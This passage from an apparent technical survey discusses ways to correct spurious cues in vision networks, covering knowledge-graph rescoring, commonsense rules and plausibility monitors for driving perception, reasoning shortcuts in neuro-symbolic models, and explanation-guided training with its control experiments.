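A knowledge graph stores general facts as links between concepts, such as "cat sits on table". In 2017, Fang, Kuan and colleagues, in *Object Detection Meets Knowledge Graphs*, used one to adjust the output of an object detector. They took ConceptNet, a graph with millions of crowdsourced facts, and measured how closely two concepts are related by how often a random walk from one reaches the other. The method then moves the scores of related objects in an image closer together:

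new score = (1 − ε) × average score of related objects + ε × original score

Suppose ε is 0.75, a possible keyboard has a score of 0.3, and the only related object is a laptop with a score of 0.9. If the laptop's score stays fixed, the keyboard's score rises to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. In one office photograph, the method used a nearby laptop to find a keyboard that the detector had missed.

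But the score would rise just as much if the object beside the laptop were a book. Shetty and colleagues found a classifier that used monitors to recognise keyboards, and using the graph means adding a very similar rule on purpose. Fang and colleagues also argue that if a detector reports a bear and a table in the same image, one of them is probably wrong. That is usually true, but a detector with this rule would be more likely to miss a bear that really was in a kitchen.

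The reported benefits did not replicate well either. Lemmens, Jancura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Object Detection Meets Knowledge Graphs*, rebuilt the method with help from one of its inventors. Nies (2023), in *Semantic Information for Object Detection*, tested it on Cityscapes street scenes. The table shows, in percentage points, how the ConceptNet version changed mean average precision (mAP) and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

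| Test | Images | Change in mAP | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | COCO | −0.1 | +3.0 |
| Lemmens and colleagues | COCO | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Lemmens and colleagues | PASCAL VOC | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Nies | Cityscapes | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Even the small gains in recall probably have little practical value, because they come from counting boxes with extremely low scores, which a real system would discard. When Lemmens and colleagues applied an ordinary score threshold on PASCAL VOC, recall did not change, and the label changes made detections worse on average.

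Some versions of the method replace the graph with counts of how often two classes appear together in the training images, and measure relatedness as the logarithm of the ratio between that frequency and the one expected by chance. Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation using a similar ratio, but calculate it after taking the core features into account. Nies built a graph from such counts in Cityscapes, reasoning that a well-constructed dataset can be more relevant to the task than general knowledge. This may suit a car that stays in similar cities, but the graph then contains the same correlations as the training data and cannot correct them. The graph also lowered the precision for cars from 44.3 to 42.7 percent with one of the two detectors.

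### Inferring a red light from other cars

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about other drivers' behavior to override a network's predictions. If a vehicle ahead is standing at a traffic light, or a group of vehicles is crossing the car's path, the program concludes that the light is red. If several vehicles change lane in the same place and no intersection explains it, the program concludes that something is blocking the road. When the rules and the network disagree, the program follows the rules, rather than weighing the two against each other as PSL does.

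In eight recordings from the CARLA simulator, accuracy on traffic lights rose by 5 to 56 percentage points. But the network was weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. It only had to decide whether the car faced a red light, and it was right less than half of the time in five of the eight recordings. For blocked roads, the rules scored 100 percent, but every recording contained a collective lane change and every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always answered "blocked" would have scored the same.

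The first traffic-light rule is the queue cue from the earlier example, which fails just after the light turns green. When Kimbrell and colleagues scored the rules alone, they left out the first few frames after each change to green, to give the program time to detect what the other vehicles were doing. The cue is most likely to be wrong in those frames.

Even so, context can be the best evidence available when rain hides the lamp. The researchers therefore tested a version that applies the rules only when the network is uncertain. With artificial noise added to the traffic-light detector, accuracy in one town rose from 64 to 96 percent. A harder test placed animals on the road. The network's training data contained no animals, and it detected none on its own. The version with rules found 29 percent of them in one town and 33 percent in another, without false alarms.

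Applying the rules only when the network is uncertain limits the damage they can do when the lamp is clearly visible, but it also limits which errors they can correct. Training tends to produce large margins on images that fit a shortcut, so a network that follows a spurious cue may well be confident, in which case the rules would not be applied.

### Monitors that flag a prediction

A plausibility monitor leaves the prediction unchanged and raises an alarm if the prediction conflicts with a rule, so it does not have to determine whether the rule or the network is right.

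Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, built a monitor on the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. To find body parts, they attached small models to the inner layers of a finished detector without changing the detector. If a pixel belongs to an arm with truth 0.8 but to a person with truth only 0.1, the truth value of the rule in Łukasiewicz logic is 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the alarm strength is 0.7. This single rule uncovered a substantial proportion of the detection errors.

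In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) trained a separate detector for eight kinds of body part. A body part that it finds outside every detected person suggests that the main detector has missed someone. The table shows results for the YOLOX detector on 11,691 everyday photographs, of which 3,221 contained at least one missed person.

| Monitor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of affected images found |
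|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 646 | 110 | 20% |
| Body-part detector | 1,283 | 228 | 40% |

The body-part monitor found twice as many of the affected images as the other monitor, and about 85 percent of each monitor's alarms were correct. It was much worse at catching false detections of people, finding only 17 percent of the images with this error, and 42 percent of those alarms were false.

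Unlike the pavement rule, the rule about limbs uses core features. A person has a head and limbs wherever they stand, so the rule should still hold in a new town. However, the body-part detector also learned from photographs and could have picked up spurious cues of its own. On a second dataset, the monitor still found 33 percent of the affected images.

False alarms are the main drawback. The body-part monitor raised a false alarm in 228 of the 8,470 everyday photographs without a missed person, or 2.7 percent. At that rate, a car processing ten images a second would get a false alarm about every four seconds, so it would probably have to wait for several alarms in a row before braking.

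Other monitors compare the detector's output with independent measurements. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes one for automated parking that checks detections against estimates of depth and motion. When the scene contained an unfamiliar object, such as an animal, the detector usually failed to recognise it, but the monitor raised the risk level and signalled the car to stop. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) addresses the opposite error and reports that a parallel check of detected cars removed many false detections.

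Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, monitor the conditions instead of the individual prediction. Their program learns readable rules about when a perception system fails, based on the weather, road type, time of day and image quality. On the driving data tested, it improved safety more than existing monitors while keeping the system available. Because its rules come from past errors, it can only warn of a spurious cue if that cue has already caused errors under recognisable conditions.

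*Drive the Thoughts* (August 2026) also applied this idea to models that explain their driving in words, testing monitors that check whether a car's planned path matches the model's stated reasoning. Human reviewers first judged the reasoning and found it reliable in only 100 of 150 cases. On those 100, the best monitor detected mismatches with an F1 score of 0.82. Seven of the nine unsafe paths contradicted the stated reasoning. The other two matched it, so this check could not have exposed them.

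## Can a network obey every rule and still learn the wrong concepts?

A network can choose the right action on every training image and obey all its rules, yet still learn the wrong meanings for the concepts in those rules. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike recognising pavements by their parked cars, a reasoning shortcut can arise even when the training data are complete and contain no misleading correlation.

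### Neuro-symbolic predictors

Reasoning shortcuts mainly concern neuro-symbolic predictors. In these, a network called the concept extractor takes an image and assigns a probability to each of several human-readable concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". Explicit rules then turn these concepts into a decision. The ROAD-R videos came with annotations for every label that the rules mention. But annotating every concept is expensive, so the training data for neuro-symbolic predictors usually give only the decision, such as "stop". The network then has to learn the concepts without concept annotations.

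DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that developers can train by gradient descent, is probably the best-known example. It finds the probability of a decision y for an image x by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations c from which the rules derive y:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all c that lead to y

Suppose the only rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the extractor assigns "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The car drives on only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it stops with probability 0.92. If the extractor swaps the two values, the result is still 0.92. On images where stopping is right, the loss falls as the probability of stopping rises, regardless of which concept raises it.

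Two other designs appear in the experiments below. One uses the semantic loss, and the other, Logic Tensor Networks, uses fuzzy logic.

### Pedestrians labelled as red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that learns with the rule that it must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its concept extractor labels both as "red light". Since the car has to stop in either case, its decisions are always correct, even on a training set that contains every possible situation.

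A developer then reuses the extractor in an ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the extractor reports a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

Formally, a reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training data even though its concepts differ from the true ones. Training longer or adding more images of the same kind therefore can't remove it.

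The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people only need correct decisions that comply with the rules, but they cause problems when someone relies on the concepts themselves. The car in the example stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. An engineer might also prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians. A reasoning shortcut can fail on familiar images as soon as the rules change, unlike ordinary shortcuts, which tend to fail when the images change.

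### Counting the mappings

Marconato and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the number of ways to misread the concepts without making a wrong decision. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the extractor reports, and β(g) the decision that follows from g under the rules. The theorem counts the mappings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

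The count includes the intended mapping, which identifies every combination of concepts correctly. The theorem assumes that the image always determines which concepts are present and that each combination leads to exactly one decision.

Two concepts give four combinations: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. Only "neither" allows the car to go, so the extractor must report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the extractor can report each as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit all the training data, and 26 of them are reasoning shortcuts.

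Now suppose the network also has to learn the ambulance's decisions, and the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. "Red light only" then becomes the one combination where the car stops and the ambulance goes, so the extractor must report it correctly too. The two combinations with a pedestrian still lead to the same pair of decisions, so the extractor can report each of them as either one, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. The three remaining shortcuts are fairly harmless, because they misreport the light only when a pedestrian is present, and then neither vehicle's decision depends on the light.

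Alternatively, developers could force each predicted concept to depend only on its own true counterpart. The "neither" combination then requires each concept to be off when its object is absent, and the two single-object combinations require each concept to be on when its object is present. This leaves only the intended mapping, even without the ambulance.

The same method shows that the number of mappings that fit depends heavily on the data. Pedestrians often cross while the light is red for cars. If the training images show pedestrians and red lights only together, the extractor can report anything for the two missing combinations, and the count rises to 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Even with separate concepts, three mappings fit. In one of them, the network never detects pedestrians and relies on the lights, which is an ordinary spurious correlation.

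| Training set-up | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Car's rule, all four combinations | 27 |
| The same, and the concepts must suffice to reconstruct the image | 6 |
| The same as the first row, plus the ambulance task | 4 |
| The same as the first row, plus labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| The same as the first row, with separate concepts | 1 |
| Car's rule, only "neither" and "both" in the data | 48 |
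| The same, with separate concepts | 3 |

The number of fitting mappings grows quickly in larger tasks. If M combinations lead to the same decision, that decision multiplies the count by M^M. For example, when the task is to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, four combinations lead to each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. With DeepProbLog or the semantic loss, any mixture of two fitting mappings also fits, so there are infinitely many more in which the extractor spreads probability over several combinations.

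### Adding rules or tasks

The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture. Researchers have tried to change each of them.

Adding a rule is easy if someone knows which one to add. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. When a pedestrian appears in a scene with a green light, the network can then no longer label the pedestrian as a red light. Consistency rules like those in ROAD-R can therefore help a network learn the intended meaning of a concept, provided that the data contain such scenes. But researchers already use this rule with BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images, and networks still learned poor concepts there. Some rules also cannot be changed. In a task where the network has to add two handwritten digits, any further restriction would alter the meaning of addition.

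Training on several tasks that share the same concepts often works better than training on one. In one experiment by Marconato and colleagues, networks were given three pairs of handwritten digits and trained to predict their sums, their products, or both. Concept quality, measured by F1, was practically zero in all three network designs after training on sums alone, but exceeded 98 percent after training on both.

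The tasks have to complement each other, and it's easy to misjudge whether they do. For example, a training set might contain only two pairs, 4 and 5 (sum 9) and 3 and 2 (sum 5). Training on the products too still allows a wrong reading, although the 2026 overview states that it leaves only the correct one. Addition and multiplication both ignore order, so a network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 still gets every answer right. A third pair, such as 3 and 4, would exclude this mistake.

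### Labelling concepts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the driving example, labelling only pedestrians leaves the same four mappings as the ambulance task, because the ambulance's decision reveals exactly whether a pedestrian is present.

However, in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts to exclude every shortcut. Each of BDD-OIA's 21 concepts is either present or absent, so there are about 2.1 million combinations, far more than the dataset has images. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

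### Reconstruction and separate processing

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts. If the extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", the second network lacks the information to draw the right one. The penalty therefore rules out mappings that merge concepts but not those that swap them, so 6 of the 27 mappings remain, including the one that exchanges pedestrians and red lights. Rebuilding a street scene is much harder than rebuilding a digit, and Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for complex real images.

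Processing each object separately, called disentanglement, can prevent reasoning shortcuts and needs no labels. Marconato and colleagues collected 30 nearly optimal training runs for each of the three designs on the three-bit task and on digit addition, with every combination in the data. Without separate processing, 83 to 100 percent of the runs ended in a reasoning shortcut, compared with none when objects were processed separately.

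Even here, the result depends on the task. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets the three-bit task wrong, because the swap changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. With two bits, it would get every answer right, so the task would not rule out this shortcut.

Objects in road scenes are harder to separate than digits because they are not neatly laid out. Even if each concept has its own network, a "pedestrian" network that receives the whole image can still respond to red lights. Developers would need a detector to cut out the objects, and the detector's errors would carry over into the concepts.

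Processing digits separately also fails when combinations are missing from the training data. In a harder version of digit addition, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and in each pair both digits were even or both were odd. Every network processed the two digits separately, and researchers tested three additional remedies. One was an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all concepts about equally often. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, in percent.

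| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for two of the ten digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the networks had F1 scores between 85 and 99 percent on the sums but read almost no digits correctly. No single remedy solved the problem, and with the semantic loss the best combination reached only 61.5 percent.

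### Results on BDD-OIA

BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images, about 16,000 of them for training, labeled with four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Its 21 concepts describe possible reasons for these actions, such as a green light, a rider or an obstacle in the left lane. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it with rules that link reasons to actions. They compared it with CBM-AUC, an earlier model that learns from concept labels and combines the concepts using learned weights instead of rules.

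| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels improved concept predictions by 21 points but worsened action predictions by about 3 points. A developer who chose between these models by their action predictions would pick one with poor concepts. Similarly, choosing by training accuracy favoured the network that relied on colour in the coloured digits. For some actions, the plain DeepProbLog model predicted the same combination of concepts regardless of what the image showed.

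Low concept scores don't prove that all the errors are reasoning shortcuts, since some concepts are rare or hard to see. Some of the labels are also poor. In many images where a left turn is possible, the concepts needed to justify it are marked as absent, and even the models trained on concept labels failed there.

A more serious problem concerns the meaning of the labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, show two BDD-OIA images in which pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. The label "person" is present when the pedestrians are the sole reason for stopping, but missing when the light is also red. They attribute this to the dataset's purpose of recording the reasons for each action. They give only this pair of images, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

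If it is common, concept labels could cause the failure they are meant to prevent. A network that copied these labels perfectly would report a red light and no pedestrian when someone crosses at a red light. An ambulance that used the network's concepts would ignore the light and drive on despite the pedestrian. Scores on BDD-OIA would not reveal the danger, because this report would match the labels and a network that detected the pedestrian would be marked wrong.

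### The ambulance test

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of test tasks. It includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same concepts and actions as BDD-OIA. Because a program generates each scene from a chosen list of concepts, the labels match what is in the image.

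This let the researchers run the ambulance example as an experiment. They trained models with the ordinary traffic rules, then tested them on a task where vehicles may cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model, some concept labels | 60 | 61 | 45 |
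| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The scores for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks fell by 18 and 10 points, as one would expect if the models had confused concepts. But the experiment had no comparison model with correct concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the confusion caused. The last three models contain no explicit rules that developers could replace, so their scores are harder to interpret. The network built on CLIP did best under the ambulance rules despite having the lowest concept score. Researchers had to estimate its concepts from its internal activity after training, which adds noise, so the concept column does not reliably rank all five models.

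The gap between decisions and concepts is wider on the other rsbench tasks. On the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog scored 94 percent for the sums but 6 percent for the digits. On Kand-Logic, a puzzle about patterns of coloured shapes, it scored 87 percent for the answers but 25 percent for the shapes and colours.

### Checking a task before training

Developers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training a network. The countrss program in rsbench translates the theorem's condition into a logical formula and counts its solutions. For three bits that all have to be 1, it finds 6 mappings, one for each ordering of the bits. For the odd-or-even task it finds 24, since the network can also flip any two bits without changing the answer. Both counts assume that the data contain every combination of bits. With only one training example, they rise to between 48 and 336.

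These counts are far below 65,536 because countrss assumes that the extractor processes concepts separately. Without that assumption, the formulas would be much too large for current solvers. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the real extractor also processes concepts separately.

Takemura and colleagues (2026), in a study described by Marconato and colleagues, examine the symmetries of the rules instead. They ask whether swapping two concept values turns one valid mapping into another. If it does, training cannot determine which mapping is right. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" fails this test because it treats both concepts alike. Rules must pass the test to exclude every unintended mapping, but passing is not enough, since a network might still merge two values that it could not swap. Takemura and colleagues therefore also provide a procedure to check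 whether the constraints leave only the intended mapping. It returns yes or no, whereas countrss estimates a number.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to use very few concept labels. Their extractor maps each image to a point in an abstract space. Each concept has a prototype, which is the average position of a few labelled examples, and a new image gets a high probability for a concept if it lies near that concept's prototype. For example, if an image's squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, its probabilities for those concepts are 88 and 12 percent.

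The distances also change the effect of the rules. In an ordinary network, a rule loss can push equally hard on all the concepts that would satisfy the rule. With prototypes, it pushes hardest on the concepts that the image already resembles. In one example from the paper, an image of a dog produces a push of about 2.0 on "dog", 0.3 on "cat", 0.25 on "duck" and 0.0005 on "shark", compared with about 1.0 on all four in an ordinary network.

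Prototypes with one labelled image per concept raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4 to 96 percent on the even-and-odd digits and from 25 to 94 percent on Kand-Logic. Part of the gain came from the labels themselves. An ordinary network pretrained on the same labelled images, plus altered copies, reached 55 percent on the digits and 91 percent on Kand-Logic. Compared with this pretraining, prototypes helped a lot with handwriting and very little with simple coloured shapes. They also need labelled examples of nearly every concept. With two Kand-Logic concepts left unlabelled, the score was only 42 percent.

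With concept labels for 126 images, the F1 score on BDD-OIA rose from 8 to 16 percent, but it varied by about 15 points between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. The model did use more concept combinations, and the share it never used fell from 82 to 35 percent. The baseline of 8 percent is far below the 39.4 percent in the 2023 experiment, so the two set-ups must differ too much for a direct comparison.

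In theory, a few prototypes can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling a concept in every image where it occurs. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for cropped digits but much less obvious for street scenes, since a scene with a pedestrian can also contain a red light and a parked lorry.

### Making the ambiguity visible

Developers who can't remove a reasoning shortcut can still try to find out which concepts it affects. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) found that existing neuro-symbolic models are usually highly confident even when their concepts are wrong. Its method, BEARS, trains several concept extractors on the same task, adds a loss term that encourages them to interpret the concepts differently, and averages their outputs.

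Suppose one extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light, and another reports every red light as a pedestrian. Both still lead to correct decisions. For an image of a pedestrian, averaging their outputs gives "red light" and "pedestrian" 50 percent each, so users can see that they shouldn't rely on either concept. Both extractors recognise green lights correctly, so the averaged confidence for green lights remains high.

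A single extractor usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it treats the concepts as independent. If it gave each of the two concepts a probability of 50 percent, there would be a 25 percent chance that neither was present, and the probability that the car should stop would be only 75 percent. In the average of the two extractors, one of the concepts is always present, so that probability stays at 100 percent.

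BEARS made three neuro-symbolic designs better at flagging their unreliable concepts on four datasets, including BDD-OIA. Ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in practice, though training that many takes a lot of computation. NeSyDM (van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) needs only one model. It fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its errors and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

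Agreement between extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement. If they all learn the same shortcut, perhaps because it is the easiest, their average will be confident and wrong. When they disagree, developers can ask people to label only the concepts they disagree on. In the BEARS experiments, this improved the concepts more efficiently than asking for labels on those that an ordinary neuro-symbolic model was unsure of.

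## Can people tell a network which evidence to use?

People can make a network rely less on a false cue by marking the cue in the training images and penalising the network for responding to it. This works best when the cue occupies a separate area of the image, such as a hospital tag or a parked car. But some such methods raise accuracy just as much when the marks are random, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the network learned anything from the marks.

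### Penalising the response to marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Training Differentiable Models by Constraining their Explanations*, proposed the best-known version. A person supplies a mask A for a training image n, with A_nd = 1 if pixel d is irrelevant to the label and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

Σₙ [ −Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ )² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

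Here ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The term with yₙₖ is the usual cross-entropy, and the λ₂ term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. The derivative in the new λ₁ term measures how much the log-probabilities change when pixel d changes slightly, and multiplying it by A leaves only the masked pixels.

Suppose a network gives a strip a 90 percent probability of being pavement, and its raw score for pavement rises by 2 per unit of brightness in a masked car pixel. The log-probability of "pavement" rises at a rate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and that of "not pavement" falls at a rate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Their sum changes at a rate of −1.6, so this pixel adds (−1.6)² λ₁ = 2.56 λ₁ to the loss. If the raw score rose by 1 instead of 2, the pixel would add 0.64 λ₁.

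In a real street scene, the mask would have to depend on the class, because car pixels are irrelevant to recognizing pavement but are the core feature for recognizing a car. Ross and colleagues call class-specific penalties a natural extension but did not try them.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁, as it was with the coloured digits, so Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the cross-entropy and the new penalty about equally large.

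The penalty can determine which rule a network learns when more than one fits the training data. In one test, two rules gave the same label for every image: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but they learned the other one when the corners were masked. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included masked images.

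In another experiment, a grey square in a corner of each image revealed the handwritten digit during training but not during testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 55 percent to about 96 percent, roughly what the same network reached on ordinary digits.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". The researchers located the patches automatically by their colour. Their method, CDEP, separates the patch's contribution to the network's output from the contribution of everything else, then penalises the patch's contribution.

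The table gives the results on test images without patches and on all test images. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Conventional, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
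| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly better than leaving out the patched images. The gradient penalty made the network much worse. Poor settings may be part of the reason, because the penalty needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and couldn't try many other settings.

The test also doesn't cover the most dangerous case, where a network that relies on patches could overlook a cancer with a patch beside it, because the dataset contains no such image. Pasting patches beside malignant lesions would measure the reliance directly.

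Masks are less useful when the false cue covers the object itself. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Conventional training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2 percent. CDEP reached 31 percent by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape. When the false cue was instead a grey square in the corner, both penalties scored at least 97 percent.

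### Leaf discs on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have a person correct the network as it trains. The network makes a prediction and shows a map of the evidence it used, the person marks whatever is irrelevant, and training continues with that correction. The correction can be a penalty or a set of counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the irrelevant part randomised. On small pictures of clothing with a misleading square in one corner, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 percent.

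Their main test used 2,410 images of sugar-beet leaf discs, healthy or infected with a fungus, on agar, a nutrient gel. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths instead of three colours, scored 99 percent. The maps suggested that it recognised infected leaves by the agar, which reflected light differently under healthy and infected discs. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid basis for classifying a leaf. The researchers therefore masked everything outside the leaf and penalised gradients there, using the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

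The researchers had no test images without the false cue, so they replaced the background. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on healthy leaves with the accuracy on infected leaves.

| Test images | Conventional | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

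In the last row, the conventional network did no better than guessing. This result is stronger evidence than the skin-lesion test because the researchers changed the cue itself. The four-point loss on the original images is typical when a network stops using a useful cue.

The same correction failed on ordinary colour images. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made the network fully ignore the background. A penalty can discourage a network from using a false cue, but it can't add information that the images lack. Only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms, and three colours contain much less information about the leaf than the full spectrum.

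### The same gain from random guidance

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether such guidance works for the reason its inventors gave. The task was visual question answering (VQA), in which a network answers a written question about an image. Networks often answer from the question alone. For example, if most "What colour" questions in training have the answer "white", a network can answer "white" without using the image. The VQA-CP dataset reveals this because the common answers differ between training and test.

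The methods HINT and SCR use human information about which image regions matter. They penalise a network if its answer is more sensitive to unimportant regions than to important ones. Both had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human importance scores inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and separately with random scores.

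| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed after every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between human, irrelevant and random guidance were not statistically significant. The guided networks also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with about 90 percent agreement between networks given human guidance and those given either alternative.

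Their explanation is that the extra loss disturbs the fit to the training data. Training accuracy fell from 84 percent to 74 with HINT and 76 with SCR, even with human guidance. A network that fits the training data less closely depends less on the answers that are common there, which helps when the test data has different common answers. On a version of the dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, human guidance lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

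To check this, the researchers replaced the guidance with a penalty that contains no information about images and pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, the network reached 48.9 percent.

Human guidance had some effect on which regions the network relied on. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in 30 percent of cases with HINT and 20 percent with SCR, more often than with the other kinds of guidance. But this had no visible effect on accuracy.

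### What a control has to rule out

Adding knowledge to training also adds a loss term, new settings to tune and sometimes extra images, and any of these can raise accuracy. A comparison with conventional training measures all these effects together. To isolate the effect of the knowledge, researchers have to train another network the same way but with the knowledge scrambled. HINT's accuracy was 8.1 points higher than that of conventional training, but only 0.1 points higher than that of the network trained with scrambled knowledge.

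This applies to the other kinds of knowledge too. The rule losses on ROAD-R raised accuracy by about a point when all the annotations were used. We can't tell how much of that gain came from the rules without testing a similar penalty with shuffled rules.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, took up the challenge. Their method combines four demands on the network:

- It should answer correctly from the important regions alone.
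- It should be uncertain without them.
- It should not respond to the unimportant regions.
- Its gradient map should match the guidance.

The table shows accuracy on test sets with a shifted distribution of answers. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
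| No guidance, random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Correct guidance | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| Random guidance | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Here the content clearly mattered. Accuracy also rose on the unshifted test sets. Shrestha and colleagues had said this should happen when a network really uses the image.

Random guidance hurt performance in this experiment, however, so it is a weak baseline. On CLEVR-XAI, correct guidance outperformed random guidance by 10.5 points, but its lead over the network trained with random regions hidden was only 4.7 points. The smaller difference is the fairer estimate of what the guidance contributed. Good controls should therefore include the best uninformative alternative as well as a scrambled version of the method.

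Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the usual tests of guidance are unfair because the image representations often lack the information that the guidance points to. The methods worked much better once the researchers corrected this. Guidance may therefore have more potential than the early results suggest, but a gain that random scores can reproduce still isn't evidence that guidance works.

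### Recording where people look

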